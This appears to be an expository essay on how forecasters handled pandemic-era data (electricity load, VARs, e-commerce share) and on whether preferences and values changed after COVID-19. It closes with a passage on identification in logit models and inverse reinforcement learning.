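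Ziel wrote in 2021 that it was not obvious which lockdown habits, such as working from home and getting up later, would last for months or years. His forecasts did not depend on knowing this, and they came third in the competition.

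## 2021 to 2026: which changes lasted, and what to do with pandemic data

A model that adapted well to lockdown could fail a second time when the lockdown ended. Day-ahead electricity forecasts had little trouble with this change, because methods such as the Kalman filter correct themselves every day. But companies that schedule power plant maintenance or buy energy in advance need forecasts up to a year ahead, and they commit money long before they can see how wrong the forecast was.

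Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, tested year-ahead forecasts for 24 European countries. Like EDF's, theirs is a generalized additive model, but it also has a level, which captures slower changes such as economic growth. In simplified form, the model updates the level every week:

new level = old level + α × (actual demand − predicted demand).

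When it forecasts the coming year, it keeps the level at its last value. For France, α averaged 0.33.

The first French lockdown lasted almost eight weeks, from March 17 to May 10, 2020. If demand stays 10 units below normal for eight weeks and then recovers completely, the model's level will have fallen by 9.6 units by the end of the lockdown, because 1 − 0.67⁸ ≈ 0.96. A forecast made in the last week of lockdown will therefore be 9.6 units too low throughout the following year. A forecast made after the first week would be only 3.3 units too low after reopening, because the model would have adapted less to lockdown.

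French demand recovered quickly, almost to its earlier level, and the forecasts made that spring stayed too low for much of the next year. Zimmermann and Ziel then added an indicator variable equal to 1 in any week with at least one day of lockdown and 0 otherwise. With this variable, the model estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts (GW) in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, and it forecast a recovery afterwards. The table gives the mean absolute error over 100 forecasts with starting dates spread over about four years.

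| Model | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| With the level | 3.76 GW | 2.32 GW |
| Without the level | 3.53 GW | 2.40 GW |
| With the level and a lockdown indicator | 3.60 GW | 2.29 GW |

The indicator helped in both countries, but no forecaster could have used it at the time. A forecast made in April 2020 would have needed the indicator's value for every week until April 2021, including the dates of reopening and any later lockdowns. Zimmermann and Ziel call this version an "oracle" because they filled in those dates afterwards. Removing the level doesn't require knowing future dates, but it made the German forecasts worse, since some changes in demand do last. Zimmermann and Ziel suggest combining the model with others in which the level gradually returns to its long-run average, as a compromise between treating the drop as permanent and treating it as temporary.

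### Keep, drop, mark or down-weight

Anyone who retrained a model after 2020 had to decide what to do with the pandemic data. Take an invented example in which a shop sells 100 units of a product a week for 40 weeks, then 200 a week during ten weeks of lockdown. The shop forecasts sales after reopening with an average of past weeks, adjusted in one of these ways:

| Treatment of the lockdown weeks | Forecast | Correct if |
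|---|---|---|
| Use only these weeks | 200 | the whole increase lasts |
| Keep them like any other weeks | 120 | a fifth of it lasts |
| Give them a quarter of the normal weight | about 106 | about 6% of it lasts |
| Drop them | 100 | none of it lasts |
| Mark them with an indicator | 100, or 200 in another lockdown | none of it lasts, but a new lockdown would have the same effect |

Each treatment assumes that a certain share of the change is permanent, and as with declaring a break in a Kalman filter, the data so far cannot show whether the assumption is right. If half the increase lasts, sales will be 150 and every forecast in the table will be wrong by at least 30. Sales after reopening soon show the new level, but the lockdown weeks remain in the records. A model that learns the usual spring pattern from three years of data, one of them 2020, may forecast a burst of panic buying every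 March.

For retailers, Adulyasak and colleagues advise against training only on data from after the shock. Many models need more data than that, and much of people's behavior had not changed. Shoppers who bought hot dogs still bought buns, for example. But a pricing model should not learn from spring 2020 that customers will pay any price for hand sanitizer. They recommend the following procedure:

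1. Divide the sales history into the time before the pandemic, the waves of panic buying and the steadier period since.
2. Draw a random sample from each of the two earlier periods and add it to the data from the steady period.
3. Train the model, measure its performance and change the proportions until the results are good enough.

If the retailer measures performance on recent sales, this procedure will choose the mix that suits the recent past, so it relies on the next few months being similar. The procedure also keeps or drops whole observations, even though a single order from March 2020 may reflect both a habit that lasted, such as buying groceries online, and one that did not, such as buying six bottles of disinfectant.

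Marking can separate the two in principle, but a simple indicator treats every week of lockdown as equally severe. Pillai and Nazir (2025), in *DemandLens*, instead use daily COVID-19 cases and deaths, averaged over seven days, to help forecast an American mattress brand's sales. Their sales data run from April 2018 to July 2024. They reason that more deaths led to stricter lockdowns, so people spent more time at home and bought more things for it. But the model gives deaths a single coefficient for the whole pandemic, so a thousand deaths a day have the same predicted effect on mattress sales in 2022 as in 2020, even though American stay-at-home orders had ended by 2022.

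*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) shows how much marking pandemic data can matter. When its model was fitted only to pre-pandemic data, the estimated effects of an economic shock grew for eight months and then faded slowly. Adding ten months of pandemic data made the estimated effects generally larger and changed how they unfolded over time. Including COVID-19 indicators as outside inputs restored the earlier estimates. The pandemic shock had much larger but shorter effects, and unemployment returned to normal after about a year. Without the indicators, the model used one set of coefficients for both kinds of shock.

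### Bigger shocks, same economy

*How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) proposed a way to estimate from the data how much to down-weight pandemic observations. A VAR, or vector autoregression, predicts each of several economic series from the recent values of all of them. The paper's VAR used monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, roughly 100 times its typical monthly change.

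In a standard VAR, the random shocks have the same typical size every month. Lenza and Primiceri multiply them by a factor s:

y(t) = C + B₁y(t−1) + … + Bₚy(t−p) + s(t) · ε(t).

Here y(t) is the list of economic series in month t, C and the Bs are coefficients to estimate, and ε(t) is a shock of ordinary size. Before March 2020, s is 1. March, April and May each get their own value of s, estimated together with the coefficients.

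If s(t) is known, dividing the whole equation by it leaves ordinary shocks on the right-hand side, so any standard method can estimate the coefficients from the rescaled data. This weights each month's squared error by 1/s(t)². The most likely values of s(t) were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April had about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month.

Setting s to 1 treats April as an ordinary month, making s infinite removes it from the estimate, and values in between reduce its weight. When Lenza and Primiceri kept the three months as ordinary data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment exploded instead of dying away. Dropping the months gave nearly the same estimates as their own method, as expected, since their method gives those months so little weight.

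The two approaches differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. A model trained only up to February 2020 has learned that monthly shocks are small, so it predicts a narrow range of outcomes for the months ahead. Lenza and Primiceri instead let the shocks shrink back to normal gradually:

s = 1 + (s_May − 1) · ρᵏ,

where k is the number of months since May 2020. They had no later data, so they started from the assumption that ρ was probably around 0.8. With a value of 20 for May, s would then be about 16 in June, 5 in December and 1.3 in December 2021. If the model's 95% range for a one-month forecast is normally ±0.2 percentage points, it would be about ±1 point in December 2020.

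In an earlier version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri warned that dropping the pandemic months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

Their method also keeps the coefficients B₁ to Bₚ the same throughout, so it assumes that the pandemic brought much larger shocks but that the economy responded to them in the usual way. In August 2020, Lenza and Primiceri thought it was too early to tell whether this was true.

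### Leaving out four months

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, preferred to exclude pandemic data when estimating their model. They evaluated forecasts of 11 US economic series that they had published every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They had built the model years earlier and deliberately left it unchanged, except that they estimated its coefficients only from data up to January 2020. They consider this sensible if the pandemic was an unusually large shock that did not change how the economy works. If it did, they write, the new data should be included and the old data perhaps given less weight.

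The model's first forecasts were too pessimistic. In May 2020, it predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. Instead, GDP returned to its late-2019 level over that period, and unemployment fell below 6%.

Dropping the spring data from the estimation could not prevent this error, because every forecast still had to start from the latest figures. Starting from the April collapse, the model projected long-lasting effects like those of the earlier recessions in its estimation data. Keeping the spring data in the estimation made the forecasts worse, and the May forecast then put GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40% below its December 2019 level.

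Professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected a faster recovery than the model did and were much more accurate that spring. They could take into account that governments had closed businesses on purpose and would let them reopen, unlike in any earlier recession in the data. From July, when the figures included part of the rebound, the model was about as accurate as the forecasters.

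For later use, Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only March to June 2020. They compared four treatments on forecasts made in January and July 2021:

| Treatment | Range of likely outcomes |
|---|---|
| Estimate from data up to January 2020 | Narrowest |
| Drop March to June 2020 | Slightly wider |
| Keep everything | Wider still |
| Lenza and Primiceri's method | Widest by a clear margin |

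The central forecasts differed little, and Lenza and Primiceri's method gave a slightly more accurate GDP forecast in January. But Schorfheide and Song judged its forecast ranges unreasonably wide, because the estimated shocks shrank back to normal too slowly.

That judgment relies on hindsight. The economy followed one path in 2021, and a calm outcome does not show that a wide range was wrong beforehand. The narrow ranges also missed some outcomes, since unemployment fell faster than the 90% range of the July 2020 forecast, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was outside the range predicted in December. A 90% range should miss a tenth of the time, so these misses do not prove Lenza and Primiceri right either. Schorfheide and Song had only 17 months of forecasts, too few for a statistical comparison.

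Both methods depend on someone knowing when the shock began. Many existing models let the size of shocks vary without needing a date, but they assume that the size changes slowly, so two or three extreme months in 2020 would make them predict large shocks for years. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) describes a model by Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens that allows any period to be an outlier, with shocks typically 2 to 20 times the normal size, without predicting that the next period will be one too. It can therefore react to a future shock unrelated to a pandemic. But it also relies on an uncertain assumption, that extreme shocks are brief, which would fail in a crisis that keeps producing them.

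Researchers were still choosing how to treat pandemic data in 2025 and 2026. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025), which estimates how far the economy is from its sustainable level of production, first treats the pandemic outliers as missing. It then looks for a common COVID-19 factor in the variation the model did not explain between early 2020 and the end of 2021, and finally estimates the changed size of the shocks with an adapted version of Lenza and Primiceri's method. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 models on forecasts from the end of 2020 onward. Only one gives the pandemic its own shock sizes, while the others use general features such as volatility that changes over time or a higher probability of extreme values.

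The same problem affects model testing, since a few months of huge errors can dominate an average over many years. Schorfheide and Song advise judging models' performance in the first months of the pandemic separately, because later performance is probably a better guide to the future. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) reports separate results for normal times, the global financial crisis and the pandemic.

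### What lasted

Total electricity demand in France quickly returned to its old path, but some people may not have resumed their old routines. If half the office workers in a city stay at home, their homes use more electricity and their offices less, so the total may hardly change.

The US Census Bureau publishes the online share of retail sales every quarter, and FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) covers 1999 to the first quarter of 2026. The share jumped from 11.2% in the last quarter of 2019 to 16.3% in the second quarter of 2020. It fell to 14.2% by the second quarter of 2022, then rose again. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 17.1%, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

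The share has risen 5.9 percentage points since 2019, but it had been rising long before the pandemic. Between the last quarters of 2014 and 2019, it went from 6.6% to 11.2%, or 0.92 points a year. The next table extends that trend in a straight line.

| Quarter | Actual share | Pre-pandemic trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.0 |
| Q2 2020 | 16.3% | 11.7% | +4.6 |
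| Q2 2022 | 14.2% | 13.5% | +0.7 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1% | 15.3% | +0.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 17.1% | 17.2% | −0.1 |

By this measure, most of the jump had disappeared within two years and all of it within five. A forecaster who treated the jump as permanent in mid-2020 and added the usual growth would have predicted 18.1% for the second quarter of 2022, 3.9 points too high. One who ignored the jump would have predicted 13.5%, 0.7 points too low.

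Training only on data from after the jump would have caused a different error. From the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2022, the share stayed between 14.2% and 15.0% and drifted slightly downward. A model trained only on those ten quarters would have predicted no further growth in online shopping's share, but it rose by another 2.1 percentage points over the next three years.

The result depends on which trend one extends, however. Here is what four versions predict for the second quarter of 2026, when the actual share was 17.1%:

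- 15.8%, if the share had kept rising by its average over the ten years to 2019;
- 17.2%, with the average over the last five of those years;
- 19.7%, with the increase during 2019 alone;
- 22.3%, if it had kept growing by the same percentage each year as in the last five years, instead of by the same number of points.

Depending on the trend line used for comparison, the pandemic left online shopping higher than it would have been, made no lasting difference, or was followed by a slowdown. The five-year line fits recent history reasonably well, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the pandemic.

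The share is also a ratio, so it can jump because people buy more online or because shops are closed, and both happened in spring 2020. It can then fall when shops reopen, even if nobody buys less online.

The latest figures also need caution. Practical Ecommerce (2026) notes that Amazon moved its Prime Day sale into June in 2026, which may have shifted billions of dollars of online spending into the second quarter. It adds that the sales figures are not adjusted for inflation, though this affects the online share only if prices rise at different rates online and in shops. For the third quarter, PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports an online share of nearly 18%, with online sales up 10.4% on the year and all retail sales up 5.6%. The Census Bureau had announced revisions to its earlier estimates for the same release, so the revisions may account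 for part of the increase from 17.1%.

The national share of shopping done online could return exactly to trend in very different ways. Perhaps the people who first shopped online in 2020 kept doing so but would have started by 2025 anyway, in which case the pandemic only brought the change forward. Or perhaps most of them went back to shops, while other people took up online shopping at the usual pace. A retailer would need to know which had happened to decide whether purchases from 2020 are still a good guide to those customers. It could tell the two apart using records that follow the same customers over time, though these would not show whether the customers who stayed online had come to prefer it.

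Groceries may differ from retail as a whole, because few people bought them online before 2020, which left more room for a lasting change. In 2023, when the overall online share of retail was still above its five-year trend, Adulyasak and colleagues expected the broad adoption of online grocery shopping to last.

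## 2020 to 2025: did people's preferences and values change?

One way to find out whether people's preferences have changed is to offer them the same choice before and after a shock. If the options and the odds are the same both times, a closed shop or an empty shelf can't explain a different answer. Several groups of economists happened to have collected such choices before the pandemic and repeated the exercise during it. They found that measured preferences hardly changed in the Netherlands and Greece, but changed a good deal in Burkina Faso, Peru and Guatemala.

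### Choices with real money

Researchers often measure risk aversion with a price list. For example, a participant chooses repeatedly between a sure amount and a lottery that pays €100 or nothing with equal probability. The sure amount starts at €10 and rises by €10 with each choice, up to €90. A participant who cares only about the average payout switches to the sure amount at around €50. One who switches at €30 is risk averse, and the number of sure amounts they take is a simple measure of their risk aversion.

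Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) measured patience in *The Robustness of Preferences during a Crisis* by offering people €75 in eight weeks or up to 21% more at a later date, and counting how often they chose to wait. Neither payment was immediate, so an urgent need for cash that week should hardly have affected the choice.

To measure generosity, researchers paired each participant with a stranger. There was a 50% chance that both would win €80 and a 40% chance that only one of them would. Participants decided in advance how much they would give the other person if they alone won.

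The researchers then drew one in ten participants and paid them according to one of their decisions, picked at random. Any decision could determine their pay, so participants had a reason to choose what they really preferred each time.

### Stability in the Netherlands and Greece

Bokern and colleagues gave these tasks to 1,035 Dutch adults in four waves. The first wave, originally a pilot for a larger study, ended about two weeks before the first Dutch lockdown.

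| Average | Feb 20–Mar 2, 2020 | Apr 22–29, 2020 | Nov 11–18, 2020 | Apr 21–29, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choices, out of 9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Patient choices, out of 9 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Gift to the other person, out of €80 | €23.5 | €24.7 | €24.7 | €24.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also found no robust change in their other measures, such as how much people dislike lotteries with unknown odds.

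Different people took part in each wave, so the figures show that average preferences stayed about the same, but not whether each person's did. Only 125 people took part before the crisis. Judging by the standard errors, the average number of safe choices could plausibly have fallen by as much as 1.0 or risen by as much as 0.1 between the first wave and April 2021. This rules out a large shift in attitudes to risk, but not a moderate one.

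Averages might also hide changes among the people the crisis hit hardest. Bokern and colleagues compared participants by whether they or someone close to them had caught the virus, how their finances and career prospects had changed, and how long they expected the crisis to last. Of the 60 comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The four do not form a clear pattern either. In one task, people whose finances had worsened were more risk averse, while people whose career prospects had worsened were less so.

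*On the stability of risk and time preferences amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about undergraduates in Athens. Drichoutis and Nayga collected about 1,000 responses to paid choices before and during the pandemic, and found no change in risk or time preferences around events such as the first deaths, the curfew and its relaxation.

### Change in Burkina Faso, Guatemala and Peru

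For *Permanent Instability of Preferences after COVID-19 Crisis*, Boutin, Petifour and Megzari (2023) repeatedly interviewed a group of women in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The women worked in the informal sector and had borrowed from a microfinance lender. They made hypothetical choices between a sure gain and a lottery, between a sure loss and a lottery, and between 5,000 CFA francs now and 20,000 in one, three, six or twelve months. The table covers the 366 women who took part all three times.

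| Share of women who | January 2020 | June 2020 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always chose the sure gain | 72% | 86% | 74% |
| always chose the sure loss | 61% | 28% | 37% |
| always chose the smaller sum now | 68% | 83% | 76% |

Boutin and colleagues conclude that preferences had not returned to their initial levels 18 months after the second survey. For losses this is clearly right, and impatience had come only about halfway back. For gains, they report that risk aversion was 11% higher in January 2022 than two years before, but their estimate averages the last two surveys:

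(86% + 74%) / 2 − 72% = 8 percentage points,

which is 11% of the initial 72%. In January 2022 itself, the share was only two points above where it had started.

By then, Burkina Faso had also gone through worsening insecurity, a food crisis and high inflation, and a coup took place while the last interviews were under way. The women's answers did not change suddenly around the date of the coup, but the slower crises could still have affected them.

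People in rural Guatemala became more willing to take risks in 2020, then less willing by 2022. For *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, Castillo and Hernandez (2025) surveyed the heads of 1,262 farming households every year from 2019 to 2022. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their willingness to take risks at an average of 4.54 in late 2019, about 6.4 in both 2020 and 2021, and 4.97 in 2022. Cab drivers in Lima, whom Aragon and colleagues surveyed in May 2019 and January 2021, also became more willing to take risks. Boutin and colleagues add that the drivers became more patient, unlike the women in Ouagadougou, who became less patient.

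Trust did not recover in Guatemala. On a scale from 1 to 4, distrust of other people rose from 2.99 in 2019 to around 3.5 in all three later surveys. However, the 2019 interviews were in person and the later ones were by phone, and people may answer such a question more warily by phone. This can't explain the whole rise, because in 2020 distrust rose more in places with more infections. The switch to phone interviews is a less likely explanation for the change in risk answers, since they fell back while the interviews were still by phone. Castillo and Hernandez call distrust a social preference, but it is at least partly a belief about how other people behave.

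### Why the results disagree

The pandemic hurt some of these people far more than others. In April 2020, 73% of the Dutch participants reported no change in their finances, and a year later more of them reported that their finances had improved than worsened. In Burkina Faso, 37% of the women's households regularly ran out of food or water. In Guatemala, willingness to take risks rose about twice as much among poor households as among the rest.

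But hardship does not explain why people became more cautious about gains in Ouagadougou and less cautious in Guatemala and Lima. Boutin and colleagues suggest that someone who has just lost money may see any lottery as a chance to win it back, and so treat a lottery over gains like one over losses. They also found that losing work made little difference to the women's answers, but women who feared running out of money moved much further than others toward the sure gain and away from the sure loss.

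The studies also measured preferences differently. The Dutch and Greek researchers paid people for their choices, while those in Burkina Faso and Guatemala asked hypothetical questions or used rating scales. But payment alone does not ensure stable results. Bokern and colleagues list other paid experiments from the pandemic, and people became more risk averse in some, became less risk averse in some and did not change in others. In one, by Aksoy and colleagues, American online workers became less risk averse in an investment task but more risk averse in a price-list task. If their general attitude to risk had changed, the results of both tasks should have moved in the same direction.

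Answers can even vary with the day's news. In *COVID‐19 Crisis*, a study of 2,240 people, risk aversion and patience both rose with daily increases in national hospital admissions. A large increase in admissions (two standard deviations) lowered people's annual discount rate, the rate at which future money loses value for them, from 4.3% to 2.6%. These daily changes look more like shifts in mood than lasting changes in preferences. A researcher who surveys people once before a crisis and once on a bad day during it could easily mistake one for the other.

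Nor did any of the studies have a comparison group that escaped the pandemic. Ideally, one would calculate

effect = change among exposed people − change among unexposed people.

Because everyone was exposed to the pandemic, a before-and-after comparison is only valid if people would not have changed without it. That assumption is reasonable over six months but much weaker over two years in Burkina Faso. Comparing places that the virus hit more or less severely helps a little. In Guatemala, willingness to take risks had risen slightly less by 2021 in places with more infections, so direct contact with the disease probably did not cause the increase.

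Even a real and lasting change in answers need not be a change in preference. Suppose someone has €100 to live on and can either take €30 for sure or enter a lottery that pays €80 or nothing with equal probability. They value the lottery at

√(money if they lose × money if they win),

which is one standard way to represent risk aversion. The lottery is then worth √(100 × 180), or about €134, compared with €130 for the sure option, so they gamble. If they lose income and have only €40, the lottery is worth √(40 × 120), or about €69, and the sure option €70. They now take the sure money, although they judge amounts of money by the same formula as before.

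Paid experiments don't solve this problem, because they control the options participants choose between but not their income outside the experiment. The problem is even worse for the hypothetical questions. A woman in Ouagadougou who prefers 5,000 francs today to 20,000 next month may need to buy food this week, or may doubt that the later money would arrive. In Guatemala, going to market in June 2020 was risky. A farmer who had to go anyway might have rated himself as more willing to take risks even though he liked them no more than before.

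### What people say is important

Values are more general than choices between lotteries. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts them into four groups: conservation (order, safety and tradition), openness to change (independence and new experiences), self-transcendence (care for other people and nature) and self-enhancement (success and power). Surveys measure them by asking people how important each value is to them.

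Daniel, Bardi and colleagues had been surveying Australians for three years when the pandemic began (*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, 2022). They surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 in November and December. Values had been stable from 2017 to 2019, so the changes in 2020 are unlikely to be ordinary fluctuations.

According to the researchers' summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, conservation values became more important at once, especially among people who worried about infection. These values had not returned to their earlier level by the end of the year. Openness to change fell at first. Later, independence and intellectual pursuits gained importance, while pleasure and enjoyment stayed low. Care for others and for nature held steady in April but had declined by late 2020, again mostly among people who worried about infection. Self-enhancement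 did not change.

The survey asked people to pick the most and least important values from short lists. This makes the scores relative, so one value's score can fall just because another's has risen. Someone who cares as much about nature as before but more about safety would appear to care less about nature.

Dutch values changed less. In May 2020, 1,281 people answered questions they had first answered in late 2017 or early 2018 for the European Values Study, a long-running survey. How often they prayed and where they placed themselves on the left-right scale hardly changed. Their trust in government and parliament rose. Political scientists call this a rally effect, because people often rally around their leaders in an emergency. They also worried more about government surveillance. Because the surveys were more than two years apart, it is impossible to tell how much of this change happened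 in spring 2020.

A study can also miss a change by starting too late. *Pandemic and value change* followed 995 Austrians from May 2020 to the spring of 2021 and found, to the researchers' surprise, that the importance they placed on security did not change. In Australia, though, the importance of security had already risen by April 2020, and the rise persisted. If Austrians reacted the same way, a panel that began in May would have missed it.

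Some shifts are brief. According to *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of German students, Bojanowska and colleagues found that security and several other values had become more important to Polish adults two weeks into lockdown, but these increases had faded two weeks later. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a similar change in Finland, where security became more important to adolescents after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, but soon returned to its earlier level.

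Income seems to matter for values too. In Italy, people whose income had fallen since the start of the pandemic were more likely than others to raise the importance they gave to conservation values, according to *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). They may have become more conservative, or they may have wanted more security because they had less of it, and their survey answers would be the same in either case.

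### Values in the news

*COVID-19 and Changing Values* (van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro, 2022) distinguishes three meanings of "value". A personal value is part of someone's personality. A social value is a standard that people share and use to justify their behavior to each other. A moral value expresses what is in fact good. Someone who isn't generous may still donate because others expect it, so a donation may reveal a social value that the donor doesn't hold personally. Social values can change when new ones emerge or when people reinterpret old ones, even if nobody's personality changes.

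Van de Poel and colleagues traced social values by counting how often news articles dealt with each of 11 values. Articles rarely name a value, so the researchers used a topic model, which represents each value as a set of words with different probabilities. They guided the model with a few words, such as "health", "safety" and "deaths" for health and safety. An article counts as addressing a value if its words resemble that value's set.

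In Reuters world news, the share of articles that addressed health and safety rose from below 10% to above 50% in the first three months of 2020. The shares that addressed democracy, privacy and socioeconomic equality fell below their normal range for 2016 to 2020. In separate collections of COVID-19 news from six countries, health and safety then fell from at least 60% of articles to about 40% by the spring, while most other values appeared more often. Van de Poel and colleagues see this as a sudden shock that may leave little lasting change in values, though their data end too early to tell.

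They distinguish how often a value appears from how important it is. Privacy may appear more often because a new app threatens it or because a new law protects it. Since each article covers only a few subjects, a surge in one value also leaves less room for others. Their measure of health and safety has a further weakness, because an article that merely reports the number of deaths uses much of the same vocabulary. The jump to 50% would probably have happened even if people had valued health no more than before.

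The timing of the shock may nevertheless explain a result that seems to contradict the Australian one. Lampert and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries and reported that they cared less about material security at the end of 2020 than at the start. But the initial interviews ran from January 23 to March 11, 2020, when the virus was already in the news, so Van de Poel and colleagues think the survey may have measured a change during the pandemic rather than one from before it.

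### A classifier that missed a change

A measuring tool can also make a real change look like stability. Health researchers use classifiers to monitor what people on social media think of vaccines. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, tested what happens when nobody updates such a classifier. They collected 57.5 million English-language tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020 and had people label 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative. The classifiers learned from these labels, and the researchers summarized the results for each week as

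sentiment = (positive tweets − negative tweets) / all tweets,

which ranges from −1 to 1.

One classifier was trained on a year of tweets up to August 2018 and never updated. Another was retrained every 90 days on the most recent year of tweets. The updated classifier showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and further in 2020, while the old one showed almost no change after 2019. By the end, the old classifier's figure was 0.3 points higher than the updated one's. Using BERT, a more advanced language model, reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

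The likely reason is that the language of vaccine opponents changed faster than that of supporters. Suppose 40 of every 100 tweets are positive, 40 neutral and 20 negative, so sentiment is 0.2. Then negative tweets that use new arguments replace 20 of the neutral ones, and true sentiment drops to 0. If the old classifier labels the new tweets as neutral because it does not recognize their arguments, measured sentiment stays at 0.2, and an analyst would conclude that attitudes had not changed.

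This is concept drift, since the link between the words of a tweet and its author's attitude has changed. The resulting errors are harder to detect than those in grocery or electricity forecasting, where forecasts could soon be checked against actual sales or demand. To detect a wrong estimate of public opinion, people have to keep labeling new tweets.

Müller and Salathé describe their classifiers as mediocre, and the human labelers often disagreed with each other, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The decline also began before the pandemic. The people who tweeted about vaccines in 2020 may not have been the same people who did in 2018, so sentiment could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

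## Telling a change of preference from a change of circumstances

Take a customer who decides every week whether to go to the grocery shop or have her groceries delivered. Before the pandemic she chose delivery 12% of the time, and during lockdown 73%. The logit model, a standard model of such choices, assumes

P(delivery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

where v is how much better delivery is for her than the shop, all things considered. At v = 0 she is equally likely to choose either. A v of −2 gives 12% and a v of 1 gives 73%, so v rose by 3 in lockdown.

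Her orders reveal the total of 3 but not what it consists of. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Taste for delivery | Infection risk in the shop | Habit or learning | Chance of delivery after the risk ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| The shop became risky | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12% |
| The shop became risky and she got used to delivery | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 31% |

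The 1.2 in the last row may come from a habit, or from one-time work she has already done, such as building a full shopping list in the app. Either way, v is −0.8 once the risk ends.

Any other three numbers that add up to 3 would fit too, so even an unlimited number of orders placed during lockdown could not single out one explanation. This is an identification problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that a quantity can still be identified if all the fitting explanations agree on it. The 73% chance of delivery during lockdown is such a quantity, but the chance after the risk ends is not, because it differs from one explanation to another.

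The effect of infection risk combines belief and preference. She may think that a trip to the shop carries a 1% chance of infection and give infection a weight of 300, or think the chance is 3% and give it a weight of 100. The risk counts for 3 in both cases. If she then learns that the true chance is 0.5%, the risk counts for 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so her chance of choosing delivery falls to 38% or 18%, respectively.

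We can't tell from her behavior after the risk ends whether her preferences changed. If she still chooses delivery 73% of the time, her taste may have changed, but she may also still believe the shop is dangerous, or the shop may have closed. If she returns to 12%, her values may still have changed. Suppose an illness in the family, just as lockdown ended, made her care twice as much about her health. With no infection to fear, this would not affect where she shops. It would show only in another outbreak, when the same risk would count for 6 instead of 3 and she would choose delivery 98% of the time.

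### Inverse reinforcement learning

The customer's choice affects only one week. Many choices have later consequences, since pasta bought today is in the cupboard tomorrow. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from sequences of such choices. It represents the goals as a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for each action a in each situation s, and assumes that the agent tries to maximize

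r(today) + γ · r(tomorrow) + γ² · r(the day after) + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the future. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, such as 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and searches for good behavior. The inverse problem starts from the behavior.

Economists worked on the same problem separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at closely related mathematics, including the logit formula. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

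A reward that merely fits past behavior is not enough to predict behavior in a changed environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the Lucas critique as the reason, and work out exactly which rewards fit. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Then for any function V, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(next situation)]

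produces exactly the observed behavior. Here λ measures how random the choices are, and V(s) is the long-run value of being in situation s. The observer can choose V freely, so there is one unknown number for every situation.

Stockpiling illustrates this freedom. Suppose a household buys pasta half the time when its cupboard is empty, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. These purchases fit a household that is indifferent to buying pasta and values a full cupboard no more than an empty one. They also fit a household for which a full cupboard is worth 2 more than an empty one but buying is unpleasant by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, perhaps because of the queue. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume that people do not look ahead. A researcher who applied such a method to the British panic buying of March 2020 would mistake a fear of shortages for a greater liking for pasta.

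### Goals and errors

So far the agent pursues its goals competently, apart from some randomness. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore split a person into a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's biases, so that

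p(R) = π.

An observer who knows only π has to infer both p and R. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is possible, because some planner always turns it into the observed behavior. Three extreme accounts fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behavior whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, in every situation.
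- The person is perfectly irrational, wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst option.

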